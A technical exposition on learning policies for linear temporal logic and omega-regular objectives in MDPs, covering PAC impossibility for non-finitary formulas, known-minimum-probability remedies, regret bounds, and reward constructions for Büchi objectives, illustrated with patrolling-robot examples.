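Learning theorists usually ask for a *probably approximately correct* (PAC) guarantee. The user picks a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must output a policy whose value is within ε of the best achievable value. The user must also be able to compute an upper bound on the number of samples in advance, using only ε, δ, the number of states and the number of actions. The bound can't depend on the transition probabilities, because the learner doesn't know them.

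The two worlds rule out such a bound for "eventually reach the goal". For any tolerance below one half, an algorithm that works in both worlds needs at least

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. With δ = 0.1 and p at one in a million, this is about 1.6 million. With p at one in a billion, it is about 1.6 billion. The worlds still have three states and two actions, so no formula based on those numbers can cover every p.

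The lower bound holds even for a learner that can place the robot in any state and try any action there, as often as its budget allows, so better exploration wouldn't solve the problem.

### Which formulas have a guarantee

The main theorem of Yang and colleagues is that an LTL objective has a PAC guarantee if and only if the formula is *finitary*, meaning that there is a fixed number of steps H after which every run has either satisfied or violated it for good. "Stay dry for the first 100 steps" is finitary, with H = 100. "Always stay dry" isn't, because a robot can stay dry for any number of steps and then fall in. "Eventually reach the flag" isn't finitary either, because a robot that hasn't reached it yet may still reach it later.

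To show that all other formulas lack a guarantee, Yang and colleagues reuse the two worlds and change only the labels on the states. For example, the formula G F dock requires the robot to visit its charging dock infinitely often. If the start and the goal are labeled "dock" and the dead end is labeled "not dock", a robot that moves to the goal stays on a dock forever, while one that moves to the dead end never visits a dock again. (Staying at the start forever would also satisfy the formula, but this has probability 0.) Every policy therefore satisfies G F dock and "eventually reach the goal" with the same probability, so the same lower bound applies.

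This works because a robot that has always been on its dock can still leave it for good at any time. Yang and colleagues call such a run *uncommittable*, meaning that however long it has continued, a suitable change in what follows would reverse its verdict. They prove that every formula that isn't finitary has an uncommittable run. For some formulas, the argument uses short chains of states in place of the single states but is otherwise the same. Alur and colleagues independently proved that there is no PAC algorithm for safety properties as a class. The theorem of Yang and colleagues is stronger because it covers each non-finitary formula individually.

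A terminal reward at step H turns a finitary formula into a task with a deadline, so the guarantee follows from older results on such tasks. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives their sample requirement as roughly SAH³/ε², up to logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. This requirement does not depend on the transition probabilities.

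A deadline makes very rare transitions unimportant. Suppose the robot must reach the goal within 1,000 steps and p is still one in a million. The best policy succeeds with probability of only about 0.001, and the worst with probability 0. A learner with no data can therefore choose either action and be within 0.001 of the best. If p were large enough to matter within 1,000 steps, the learner would soon observe the transition.

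However, making the deadline H ten times as long multiplies the sample requirement by about a thousand. The automaton that tracks the formula also multiplies the number of states, and in the worst case its size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

### Fifteen algorithms on the same problem

Yang and colleagues also tested whether existing algorithms need more samples when the decisive transition is rarer. They combined five published ways of turning an LTL formula into rewards with three standard learning algorithms, giving fifteen combinations. One test used "eventually reach the goal" in a world like those above, with five values of p between 0.1 and 0.001 and 21 sample budgets between 10 and 100,000 steps. For each of the 105 pairs of p and budget, they ran each algorithm repeatedly and estimated how often it found a policy within 0.1 of the best.

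For every value of p, this success rate rose from near 0 to near 1 as the budget grew, but an algorithm needed a larger budget to reach 90% when p was smaller. The other combinations gave similar results, as did a second test on a grid with sticky tiles and traps.

Yang and colleagues describe the growth in samples as exponential, but their lower bound grows more slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/p. For a success rate of 90%, it rises from 16 samples at p = 0.1 to about 1,600 at p = 0.001. That is manageable for a user who knows p, but a user who doesn't can't tell which of the five curves applies, and so can't tell when to stop. The experiments show that this difficulty already affects ordinary algorithms at probabilities that aren't especially small, though it takes the theorem to establish that no better algorithm exists.

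### How discounted reward avoids the problem

Discounted reward has a PAC guarantee in the same two worlds. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 when it arrives at the goal, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. The best policy then has the value

γp / (1 − γ(1 − p)) ≈ 0.0001

when p is one in a million, because the robot usually arrives so late that the reward is worth almost nothing. The worst policy has the value 0. Every policy is therefore within 0.0001 of the best, and a learner that has seen nothing meets any reasonable tolerance.

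The learner hasn't found out which action leads to the goal, but it can still satisfy the guarantee for discounted reward with a policy that ends in the dead end with probability 1. The guarantee is correct, but it is useless to a designer who wanted the robot to reach the goal eventually.

Raising the discount factor makes the objective more faithful but harder to learn. With γ = 0.9999999, the best policy is worth about 0.91, so the learner must now distinguish between the actions. But rewards now matter for about ten million steps, so the guarantee requires more samples, and that number grows without bound as γ approaches 1.

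### Objectives that depend little on the distant future

*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) gives a general condition that explains these cases. An objective is *uniformly continuous* if, for every ε > 0, there is a number of steps H such that any two runs that agree on their first H steps have payoffs within ε of each other. The paper proves that every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable.

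The proof turns the objective into one with a deadline:

1. Choose H so that what happens after step H changes the payoff by at most ε/3.
2. Give each run the payoff it would have if, after step H, it continued in some fixed way, such as repeating one state and action forever. This changes no payoff by more than ε/3.
3. Treat the entire history up to step H as the current state, and pay the new payoff as a single reward at step H.
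4. Use a standard algorithm for rewards with a deadline to find a policy within ε/3 of the best.

The learned policy is then within ε of the best for the original objective. Learning contributes an error of up to ε/3, and changing the payoff contributes up to ε/3 twice, because it may overvalue the learned policy and undervalue the best one.

Discounted reward passes the test because, for rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible difference is γ^H/(1 − γ), which approaches 0 as H grows. With γ = 0.99, it falls below 0.01 at H = 917.

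For the objective "eventually reach the goal", the first H steps of a run don't always determine its payoff, however large H is. A run that stays at the start for H steps has payoff 0 if it stays there forever and payoff 1 if it then goes to the goal.

Average reward fails in the same way. If the robot earns 1 for every step at the goal and 0 elsewhere, the same two runs have long-run averages of 0 and 1. In each of the two worlds, the right action has an average reward of 1 and the wrong one 0, so the lower bound on the number of samples also applies here. Yang and colleagues note in their earlier paper that learning theorists already knew that average reward has no guarantee without extra assumptions about the environment.

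| Objective | Payoff of a run | Steps that determine the payoff to within 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay dry for the first 100 steps | 1 or 0 | 100 |
| Discounted reward, γ = 0.99 | a number | 917 |
| Eventually reach the flag | 1 or 0 | no number is enough |
| Average reward | a number | no number is enough |

Some logical objectives therefore have a guarantee and some don't, and the same is true of reward objectives.

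A logical formula can also be uniformly continuous if its operators are redefined. In *geometric LTL*, a variant that the continuity paper covers, each "eventually" or "always" expires with a fixed probability at every step. Discounting can represent a chance of breakdown at each step, and expiry has the same effect. "Eventually reach the goal" with an expiry probability of 0.01 is therefore the same objective as discounted reward for arrival with γ = 0.99, and it is learnable for the same reason. The paper also shows that the rewards produced by a published translation from LTL are PAC-learnable for any fixed values of its two discount factors. This guarantee does not extend to the original formula.

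An objective can be learnable without being uniformly continuous. Yang and colleagues construct an objective that gives every run a payoff of 1, except for one run with an intricate pattern that never repeats. The payoff is discontinuous at that run, but any memoryless policy in a finite MDP avoids it with probability 1, so there is nothing to learn. They know of no objective used in practice that behaves like this.

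The theorem also doesn't guarantee by itself that an unfamiliar objective is practical to learn. The 2021 paper required the number of samples to grow no faster than a polynomial, while the 2023 paper only requires it to be finite. The construction treats each possible history as a separate state, and with three states and two actions, there are already about 60 million histories of ten steps. Discounted reward has its own algorithms, which are much more efficient.

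### If the smallest probability is known

The impossibility result assumes that p could be arbitrarily small. If the designer knows a lower bound p_min on all non-zero transition probabilities, the learner can rule out a transition with high confidence after enough attempts without seeing it. If an action could leave the start state, the probability of never seeing it do so in n attempts would be at most (1 − p_min)^n. When p_min is one in a million, this bound falls to 1% after about 4.6 million attempts, so a learner that has seen no exit by then can be 99% confident that there isn't one.

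If the learner tries every action enough times, it can work out which transitions exist, which is most of what it needs to answer questions about probability 1. It can also estimate the remaining probabilities from how often each transition occurs. Several papers use this approach to obtain PAC guarantees for LTL. Others assume different knowledge, such as how long the MDP takes to settle into its long-run behaviour.

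The same difficulty and remedy appear when the policy is already given. Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026), in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, ask whether samples can certify that a policy reaches its target with probability 1. Their certificate assigns each state a non-negative number that must fall by at least a fixed amount per step, on average, until the robot reaches the target. Without further knowledge, no algorithm can produce or check such a certificate within a number of samples that depends only on the size of the MDP and the required confidence, because a policy that waits at a door that opens once in a million steps looks the same for a long time as one that waits at a wall.

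If p_min is known, the learner can estimate the MDP and use the expected number of steps to the target as the certificate, because that number falls by exactly one per step. The certificate remains valid in the true MDP if the total error in the estimated probabilities is less than 1/B, where B is the largest expected number of steps from any state.

B can be enormous. The general bound is D/p_min^D, where D is the largest number of transitions the robot needs to reach the target by the shortest route. For p_min = 0.1 and D = 10, the bound is 10¹¹ steps.

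Akshay and colleagues found that the condition is stricter than necessary. The certificate remained valid in all seven test MDPs, including three where the condition failed. In the most extreme case, an MDP with 100 states, B was about 10,667, so the condition allowed a total error of about 0.00009, but the actual error was 0.01. However, the tests created each "true" MDP by slightly changing the learned one, so they don't show how many samples a learner would need to reach that accuracy.

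Akshay and colleagues call the assumption of a known p_min mild. That seems right for a simulator, where someone specified the probabilities, but it is less convincing for a physical robot. An engineer who sets p_min to 0.001 because nothing rarer has come up in testing is relying on the kind of evidence that fails in the two worlds. If the true value is one in a million, the guarantee doesn't apply, and the engineer may not be able to tell from the data.

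A more cautious option is to report an interval for the best achievable probability and let the user decide whether it is narrow enough. Yang and colleagues point out that the interval can be as wide as 0 to 1. After 10,000 uneventful steps in one of the two worlds, the learner would have little basis for a narrower one.

### Guessing the smallest probability in stages

The staged algorithm of Palasamudram and colleagues doesn't need to know p_min. At stage k, its guess for p_min, the tolerance ε and the permitted failure probability δ are all 1/2^k. Each stage has four steps:

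1. Run many simulations and count how often each action leads to each state. Most of the time the robot takes the action that currently looks best, but sometimes it acts at random so that it continues to explore.
2. Subtract a safety margin from each observed frequency, which gives a cautious estimate of each transition probability. The margin shrinks as the number of observations grows.
3. Merge any group of states in which the robot can stay forever into a single state. The algorithm accepts such a group only after trying each action in it often enough that an exit with the guessed probability would probably have appeared.
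4. Compute a lower and an upper bound on the probability of reaching the goal from each state, and choose the policy with the best upper bounds. Some probability is left over after step 2. The lower bound assumes that it leads to failure, and the upper bound assumes that it leads to the goal.

Without step 3, a loop with no way to the goal could keep an upper bound of 1 forever, because a robot going round the loop provides no evidence against that bound.

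In the two worlds, with p at one in a million, the guess at stage 10 is about 0.001. If the algorithm accepts an error of 0.001 for each action, it wrongly classifies the start as a trap after about 7,000 attempts without an exit. At stage 20, the guess falls below one in a million, and from then on the algorithm tries each action often enough before classifying a state as a trap.

The proof that the algorithm eventually produces only optimal policies has three parts. First, once the guess is at or below the true p_min, each stage has a PAC guarantee. Second, the tolerance eventually becomes smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best, so any policy within the tolerance is optimal. This gap is positive because there are only finitely many deterministic policies that depend only on the current state. Third, the failure probabilities 1/2^k have a finite sum, so with probability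 1 only finitely many stages fail, by the Borel–Cantelli lemma.

Palasamudram and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the gap, which in principle gives the stage at which the tolerance becomes small enough. The bound is extremely pessimistic. For the two worlds, the actual gap is 1, but the bound is about 4 × 10⁻⁷⁸, which the tolerance reaches at stage 258. The user would also have to know the denominators of the transition probabilities to calculate it.

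The experiments used nine standard benchmarks from probabilistic verification, with ten runs of each. The learned policy reached its final performance at stage 2 in the median benchmark. Five of the nine illustrate the range:

| Benchmark | States | States visited | Best possible probability | Learned policy | Stage | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJ 3 | 7 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 55 |
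| Dining Philosophers | 956 | 46% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 35,487 |
| Rabin 3 | 27,766 | 3.9% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 453,868 |
| Pacman | 498 | 47% | 0.55 | 0.54 | 7 | 9,950,147 |
| CSMA 2-2 | 1,038 | 93% | 0.50 | 0.49 | 2 | 569,282,328 |

The algorithm found good policies well before it could verify them. On Dining Philosophers, the policy was optimal from stage 2, but the lower and upper bounds only began to converge around stage 16. A user who didn't already know the answer would therefore have had to wait much longer to confirm that the policy was good.

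These results don't directly test the theorem. It requires, in the paper's words, an "astronomically large" number of simulations, so the experiments used far fewer and added a shortcut for detecting loops. They also provide little evidence about rare transitions. At stage 2, the guess for p_min is still 1/4, so policies that are optimal by then probably don't depend on very rare transitions. In another benchmark, Zeroconf, the best achievable probability is 0, so every policy is optimal.

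### Adding up the losses during learning

A PAC guarantee applies to the policy at the end of training, and the staged algorithm's guarantee applies to the distant future. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, instead measure how much the agent loses along the way. If v* is the best achievable satisfaction probability and v_k is that of the policy in episode k, the *regret* after K episodes is

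R(K) = (v* − v₁) + (v* − v₂) + … + (v* − v_K).

A learner that always picks the wrong action in World 1 loses 1 per episode, so its regret after K episodes is K. An algorithm is *regret-free* if its average loss per episode, R(K)/K, tends to 0 as K grows.

Earlier regret-free algorithms for endless tasks typically required that the agent can reach every state from every other state. LTL objectives often violate this requirement even if the environment meets it. For example, the automaton for "reach the flag and never get wet" stays in its "wet" state forever, even after the robot leaves the water. Majumdar and colleagues solve this by resetting the robot to its starting position when it fails.

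Their basic algorithm handles tasks in which the robot must reach a goal and avoid certain states. Before each episode, it works out which transition probabilities are consistent with the data so far and chooses the policy that would do best under the most favourable of them. This optimism makes the robot try actions that have little data. Each episode ends when the robot reaches the goal or a deadline passes, and the deadlines gradually lengthen. For a general LTL formula, the algorithm first learns which transitions exist. It can then identify the groups of states where the robot can stay forever and satisfy the formula, and treat reaching one of them as the goal.

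With high probability, the regret over K episodes grows roughly as √K. The average loss per episode therefore falls roughly as 1/√K, so a hundred times as many episodes make it about ten times smaller. In a gridworld experiment, the algorithm converged in fewer episodes than an earlier PAC algorithm for LTL.

This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the algorithm takes p_min as an input. The regret bound also contains a factor for the length of the longest episode. The worst-case limit on that length depends on p_min raised to the power of the number of states. When p_min is one in a million, the limit for the two worlds is above 10¹⁹ steps, although a robot that repeats one action leaves the start after a million steps on average.

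An agent with low regret can keep making mistakes forever. For example, a learner in World 1 that chooses the wrong action only in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on has a regret of about √K after K episodes. Palasamudram and colleagues make this objection to regret guarantees, and their own staged algorithm does eventually stop producing bad policies. But Majumdar and colleagues' guarantee bounds the average loss after a given number of episodes, at a chosen level of confidence. The staged algorithm gives no such bound unless the user knows whether its guess has already fallen below p_min.

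## Patrolling forever, with certainty or with the highest probability

A security robot must visit a server room infinitely often, which is written G F room in LTL. As with the charging dock, no finite part of a run can confirm or refute this. Adding or removing a finite stretch at the start of a run never changes whether the run satisfies the property. Kazemi and colleagues call such properties *fairness* properties.

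A designer can require that the robot patrol forever almost surely, meaning with probability 1, or ask for the policy with the highest probability of patrolling forever. If some policy achieves probability 1, both objectives select the same policies. If none does, the first objective can't be met, and it doesn't distinguish a policy that succeeds in 90% of runs from one that succeeds in 1%. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) give this as their reason for computing the highest probability in *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs*.

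### Certainty depends only on what is possible

Suppose the server room door sticks and opens only once in a hundred attempts. A robot that keeps trying gets in after a hundred attempts on average, and it can do the same each time it leaves, so it visits the room infinitely often with probability 1. If the door opens once in a million attempts, visits are much rarer, but the probability is still 1.

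Now suppose that the robot has to pass a staircase on every round, and that each time it has a one-in-a-million chance of falling down the stairs, which would end its patrol permanently. It survives 10,000 rounds with probability about 0.99. But its probability of surviving n rounds is 0.999999ⁿ, which tends to 0 as n grows, so it patrols forever with probability 0. The same is true for any fixed nonzero probability of falling, however small. If a fall were impossible, the robot would patrol forever with probability 1.

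van der Vegt, Watanabe and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Verification of Almost-Sure Büchi Objectives in MDPs*, use a test that involves no probabilities. Take a policy that depends only on the current state. It visits the room infinitely often almost surely if and only if the room remains reachable from every state the robot can get to under that policy.

If the policy passes the test and the MDP has N states, the robot reaches the room within N steps with at least some probability c > 0, wherever it is. The probability that it makes no visit in kN steps is then at most (1 − c)ᵏ, which tends to 0 as k grows. The same argument applies after every visit. The exact transition probabilities affect c, but c is positive for any probabilities that allow the same transitions. If the policy fails the test, the robot has a positive probability of entering a state from which it can never reach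 the room again.

Considering only policies of this kind loses nothing. According to *Symbolic Algorithms for Qualitative Analysis of Markov Decision Processes with Büchi Objectives* (2011), if any policy succeeds almost surely, then so does some policy that depends only on the current state. The classical algorithm finds all the states from which certainty is achievable:

1. Treat every state as a candidate.
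2. Call an action safe if all its possible outcomes are candidates. Keep only those candidates from which the robot could, with luck, make another visit to the room using safe actions alone.
3. Repeat step 2 until no more candidates drop out.

In the staircase example, the state "fallen" drops out first, because no visit can follow it. Passing the staircase is then no longer safe. If the robot has no other way to the room, every remaining state drops out in the next round. If there is also a ramp, the states along the ramp remain.

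Chatterjee and colleagues list robustness to errors in the transition probabilities as an advantage of asking about certainty. The answer is robust to errors in the size of a probability, but not to missing transitions. An engineer who leaves the fall out of the model because nobody has ever seen one will conclude that the robot patrols forever with probability 1, when the true probability is 0.

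It can also be much easier to check whether the robot can meet its objective with certainty. If the robot can't fully observe its own state, no algorithm can decide in general whether some finite-memory policy meets the objective with probability at least λ, for λ strictly between 0 and 1. Chatterjee and colleagues implemented an algorithm that decides whether some finite-memory policy meets it with probability 1. The algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case, but it solved a range of robot planning examples from the literature.

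There is a similar difference for large models made of connected parts, such as the floors of a building. For certainty, van der Vegt and colleagues only need to determine which sets of exits the robot can restrict itself to on each floor, and whether it can visit the room on the way. One of their algorithms avoids listing all these sets and runs in polynomial time. For exact probabilities, the corresponding computation can take more than polynomial time, even if each floor has only a few exits.

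### When no policy is certain to succeed

Suppose the robot starts its shift with enough battery for 50 visits. If it reaches the charger in the east wing, it can recharge and patrol forever. It can try to enter the wing through a fire door, which works with probability 0.3, or by a goods lift, which works with probability 0.25. If the attempt fails, the robot is stuck for good. It can also skip the east wing and start patrolling at once, but then it stops after 50 visits. It has to choose at the start of the shift, because both ways into the east wing close afterwards.

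No policy patrols forever with probability 1. The best policy uses the fire door and succeeds with probability 0.3. If the lift worked with probability 0.35, the best policy would use it instead, although the same transitions are possible in both cases.

For a known MDP, Palasamudram and colleagues describe a standard solution in two steps:

1. Find the set X of states from which certainty is achievable, using only the possible transitions.
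2. Find the policy with the highest probability of reaching X, using the exact probabilities.

In the example, X is the east wing, and step 2 compares 0.3 with 0.25.

The two steps give the right answer because, in a finite MDP, an endless run eventually settles with probability 1 into an *end component*, a group of states and actions that the robot can keep using forever without risk of leaving the group. If the run visits the room infinitely often, the room must be in that group. The robot could then patrol with certainty from any state in the group, so the run has reached X. A policy's probability of patrolling forever is therefore at most its probability of reaching X. Conversely, a robot that reaches X can switch to a policy that is certain to succeed from there.

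The same method works for every omega-regular property. The designer combines the MDP with an automaton for the property, into an MDP whose states each pair the robot's position with the automaton's memory state. Accepting transitions then replace visits to the room. Step 2 is still "eventually reach the goal", so a rare transition can make it just as hard to learn.

Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues solve a version in which the designer knows only a range for each probability and wants the best worst-case result. Suppose the fire door lets the robot through with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4, and the lift works with a probability between 0.25 and 0.3. The robot should now take the lift, which guarantees a probability of at least 0.25, compared with 0.2 for the fire door.

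The algorithm starts with some policy and repeatedly improves it in one of two ways. It can switch to an action that leads to states with higher guaranteed probabilities, or it can look for a new way to succeed with certainty within part of the MDP. The second is necessary because a robot that always stands still has a value of 0 everywhere, even next to the server room, so no change to a single action looks like an improvement.

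### Ending the run at a visit

A learner that doesn't know the MDP can't carry out the two steps directly. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* instead constructs a reward that lets ordinary learning algorithms solve the problem. The construction has a parameter ζ (zeta), a number between 0 and 1:

1. The agent acts in the MDP while a Büchi automaton tracks the run.
2. Whenever the automaton takes an accepting transition, the run ends with probability 1 − ζ, and the agent receives a reward of 1. With probability ζ, the run continues as usual.
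3. The agent receives no other rewards, and there is no discounting.

For patrolling, the automaton needs only one memory state, and each visit to the room is an accepting transition. For "eventually stay on the dock forever", a Büchi automaton must choose when to start requiring that the robot stay on the dock. During training, the agent makes this choice as an extra action. The agent can't see the future, so with some automata it would miss runs that satisfy the property. The construction therefore uses *limit-deterministic* automata, which have no choices left after the first accepting transition. Under a mild further condition, the agent can then achieve the true highest probability of satisfying the property.

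A run with exactly n visits ends in a reward with probability 1 − ζⁿ. A run that would otherwise contain infinitely many visits ends in a reward with probability 1, because ζⁿ tends to 0. A policy's expected reward, or score, is therefore

Pr(infinitely many visits) + (1 − ζ) Pr(exactly 1 visit) + (1 − ζ²) Pr(exactly 2 visits) + …

The first term is the satisfaction probability, and the others are a bonus for runs in which the robot makes some visits and then stops. The time between visits doesn't affect the score, because the run can end early only at a visit. Ordinary discounting, by contrast, amounts to a chance of breaking down at every step, so it penalises long journeys.

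If some policy patrols forever with probability 1, it scores 1 for every ζ. A policy that sometimes stops after n visits misses the reward in a fraction ζⁿ of the runs where it stops, so it scores less than 1. Maximizing the score therefore gives a policy that patrols forever with probability 1 for any ζ, even ζ = 0.5.

If no policy is certain to succeed, the bonus can change the ranking. The robot with the 50-visit battery shows this:

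| ζ | Start at once: 50 visits, then stop | Try the fire door: patrol forever with probability 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| 0.999 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

With ζ = 0.99, the agent prefers a policy that never satisfies the property. The scores are equal at ζ ≈ 0.993, and above that value the fire door scores higher.

The paper proves that some threshold below 1 always exists. The bonus for n visits, 1 − ζⁿ, is at most n(1 − ζ). A policy's total bonus is therefore at most (1 − ζ) times the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles into its final group of states. If ζ is close enough to 1 that this bound is less than the gap between the best policy and the next best, the bonus can't change which policy comes first. For the two policies in the table, ζ > 0.994 is enough, because 50(1 − ζ) is then less than 0.3.

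To calculate the threshold, the designer needs the gap and the number of visits, which both depend on the unknown transition probabilities. If the battery lasted for 5,000 visits, ζ would have to be above about 0.99993. So no single value of ζ is high enough for every MDP, a weakness it shares with the discount factor for reaching a goal.

### Choosing ζ in practice

Even when certainty is achievable, a low ζ can make learning difficult. One experiment in the paper uses an MDP with a single choice between two chains of states. The first chain has accepting transitions throughout but none after it ends. The second has none until its end, where the agent can take them forever. Always choosing the second chain is certain to succeed, and in theory it is optimal for any ζ. But if the first chain has 20 accepting transitions and ζ = 0.5, the two scores differ by only 0.5²⁰, about one in a million.

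With low values of ζ, the learning algorithm could not distinguish the two chains after 20,000 episodes. The software then chose between them at random, which gave a satisfaction probability of 0.5. As ζ increased towards 1, the satisfaction probability jumped to 1.

The learned policies achieved the best possible probability in all 21 test models. But in 19 of them that probability was 1, in which case every ζ is correct in theory. Only two models had a best probability below 1, so the tests provide little evidence about how easy it is to choose ζ in such cases.

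High values of ζ also delay rewards. With ζ = 0.999, a patrolling robot makes a thousand visits on average before it receives its reward. In *Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning of Omega-Regular Objectives*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) suggest two ways to provide rewards earlier without changing the ranking of policies.

The first is to give a reward of 1 at every accepting transition and still end the run there with probability 1 − ζ. This multiplies every policy's expected reward by 1/(1 − ζ). With ζ = 0.99, the average reward is about 39 for the 50-visit policy and 30 for the fire door. The total varies a lot from run to run, because a run can end at the first visit or continue for hundreds more.

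The other option is to let all runs continue and give a reward of 1 for the first visit, ζ for the second, ζ² for the third and so on. The expected rewards are the same as before, but the 50-visit policy now gets the same total reward in every run. But the learning algorithm must support discounting only at accepting transitions, and standard software often doesn't. If the algorithm also discounts at every step, that discount factor has to be close enough to 1 as well.

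### Why Rabin-automaton rewards fail

The ζ construction was a response to a flaw in earlier work by Sadigh and colleagues (2014), who derived rewards from a *Rabin automaton*. A Rabin automaton never has a choice of moves, and its acceptance rule is more complicated than a Büchi automaton's. The rule uses one or more pairs, each with a set of good transitions and a set of bad ones. The automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run takes good transitions infinitely often and bad ones only finitely often.

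Sadigh and colleagues gave each pair its own reward function, with a positive reward for good transitions and a penalty for bad ones. They claimed that, with a high enough penalty and discount factor, maximising the reward for at least one pair produces a policy that satisfies the property with probability 1, if such a policy exists.

The counterexample in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* is a grid of four cells. A robot starts in the top left cell. The top right cell has dock A, the bottom left cell has dock B, and the bottom right cell is forbidden. At each step, the robot can rest or go. If it goes, it moves to the other cell in its row with probability p and to the other cell in its column with probability 1 − p. The property requires the robot to settle at one of the docks forever and never enter the forbidden cell.

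The robot can do this with certainty by going once and then resting wherever it arrives. But the automaton has one pair for each dock, so each reward function pays for only one of them. With the reward for dock A, a robot that arrives at dock B earns nothing by resting there, so it goes again. It then enters the forbidden cell with probability p and returns to the start with probability 1 − p. If x is its probability of eventually reaching dock A, then

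x = p + (1 − p)²x, which gives x = 1/(2 − p).

The same calculation for dock B gives 1/(1 + p). With p = 1/2, both values are 2/3, so each reward function produces a policy that fails in a third of runs, although another policy never fails.

The Rabin method requires the designer to choose a pair before the run starts, when nobody knows which dock the robot will reach. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton lets the agent make this choice after the first move.

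### Average reward, with and without memory

Maximising the long-run average reward, with a reward of 1 for every accepting transition, can favour a policy that is less likely to satisfy the property. This is so even though average reward seems a natural fit for patrolling, because it ignores any finite stretch at the start of a run. The same paper also gives a counterexample for this case. A robot can follow a safe loop that takes it to a green zone at every second step, for an average reward of 1/2. It can also take a gamble that leads with probability p to a place where it is in a green zone at every step, and otherwise to a forbidden zone. The gamble has an average reward of p. With p = 0.9, the robot gambles, although the safe loop satisfies the property with certainty.

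The failure depends on the robot being unable to recover from a lost gamble. Kazemi and colleagues study MDPs in which the robot can get from any state to any other. In these MDPs, the best probability of patrolling forever is either 0 or 1, so certainty is achievable whenever success is possible. Rewarding visits then works, because a robot in a place with few visits can always move to a place with more.

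As in the task with the flag and the water, the automaton can still get stuck even if the robot can't. For "eventually stay on the dock forever, or eventually stay off it forever", the automaton can't undo a wrong commitment to one of the two options. Kazemi and colleagues therefore add an action that resets the automaton but incurs a penalty. The agent can then learn in a single endless run, without anyone returning the robot to its starting position. The penalty must be large enough that resetting again and again is never worthwhile, and how large depends on the MDP.

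The guarantee covers only policies that depend on the current state of the robot and the automaton. For "eventually stay on the dock forever", a policy with unlimited memory could stay on the dock for one step, reset, stay for two steps, reset, stay for three, and so on. The resets become so rare that the policy's average reward is as high as if it never reset. But it commits and resets forever, so the automaton never accepts.

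*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for MDPs in general, some omega-regular properties have no reward function that depends only on the current step and preserves optimal policies. Its example is a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. A car that visits once and then stays at home forever has the same long-run average reward as a car that never leaves home, because both averages equal the reward for staying at home. Any such reward function therefore ranks the two policies equally, although only the first satisfies the property. The result holds even if the designer knows the MDP completely.

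Unlike patrolling, the petrol example depends on a single event early in the run. But Le and colleagues prove a similar result for a patrolling task when one reward function must work for all transition probabilities. The argument is much like the one that rules out discounted reward for reaching a goal. The robot can jump through a gate, which puts it in the server room for good with probability p and otherwise traps it outside. Or it can wait by a door that opens with probability q at each step, and return to wait again after each visit.

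When p = 1 and q = 0, the reward for being in the room must be higher than the reward for waiting. If q is slightly above 0 and p slightly below 1, only waiting satisfies the property with certainty. But the robot by the door spends nearly all its time waiting, so jumping still has the higher average reward.

A reward machine solves this problem because it can pay for waiting only after the door has opened at least once. The one that Le and colleagues construct works roughly like this:

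1. The machine records every transition that has occurred in the run so far.
2. It checks whether the recorded transitions contain a *route*, which assigns one action to each of a group of states so that the robot stays in the group and keeps making visits.
3. It pays 1 for every step on the route. If the robot chooses a different action, the payments stop until a transition occurs that the machine hasn't recorded before.

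The route must assign one action to each state. Otherwise, the robot could collect rewards for resting forever in a corridor outside the server room, without ever going in.

A run's long-run average reward is 1 if the robot eventually follows a route forever, and 0 otherwise. Any unrecorded outcome that led off the route would eventually occur, because the robot repeats each action on the route infinitely often. So a robot that follows a route forever also patrols forever, with probability 1. Conversely, a robot that could patrol with certainty from its current state can follow a route there instead. The highest average reward therefore equals the highest satisfaction probability, and there is no ζ to choose. For the robot with the 50-visit battery, starting at once scores 0 and the fire door scores 0.3. A policy whose average reward is within ε of the best also has a satisfaction probability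 within ε of the best.

The drawback is the machine's size. With 100 possible transitions, it may need a separate memory state for each of 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, the machine needs hardly more memory than the automaton for the property. The machine also needs the robot's actual states and actions as input. Alur and colleagues had already shown that no such translation exists if the machine receives only labels such as "room".

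Average reward has no PAC guarantee either, so Le and colleagues prove only that an agent can learn an optimal policy in the limit. At stage k, their algorithm solves a discounted problem with discount factor 1 − 1/k, to within 1/k of the best value and with failure probability 1/k². With probability 1, every policy it produces from some stage on is optimal. Palasamudram and colleagues understate this result by describing it as convergence of the value alone. But they are right that the proof does not indicate when the optimal policies appear, and that Le and colleagues did not implement the algorithm.

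### One rover or a fleet of drones

Paying for time in the green zones is a mistake if the aim is to satisfy the property with the highest probability. It is correct for a different aim, as Falah, Guha and Trivedi (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular Specifications on Continuous-Time MDP*, show. They study MDPs in which each action takes a random amount of time, and they read the same Büchi automaton in two ways:

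- *Satisfaction semantics*: maximise the probability of visiting accepting states infinitely often.
- *Expectation semantics*: maximise the expected long-run share of time spent in accepting states.

The paper illustrates the two readings with a mission to Mars in which a vehicle has to avoid a crevasse and keep visiting the green zones. If the vehicle loops between the base and a green zone, it never goes near the crevasse and spends half its time in the green zone. A riskier route leads with probability 0.9 to another green zone, where the vehicle can stay, and with probability 0.1 into the crevasse.

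| | Safe loop | Risky route |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of satisfying the property | 1 | 0.9 |
| Expected share of time in a green zone | 0.5 | 0.9 |

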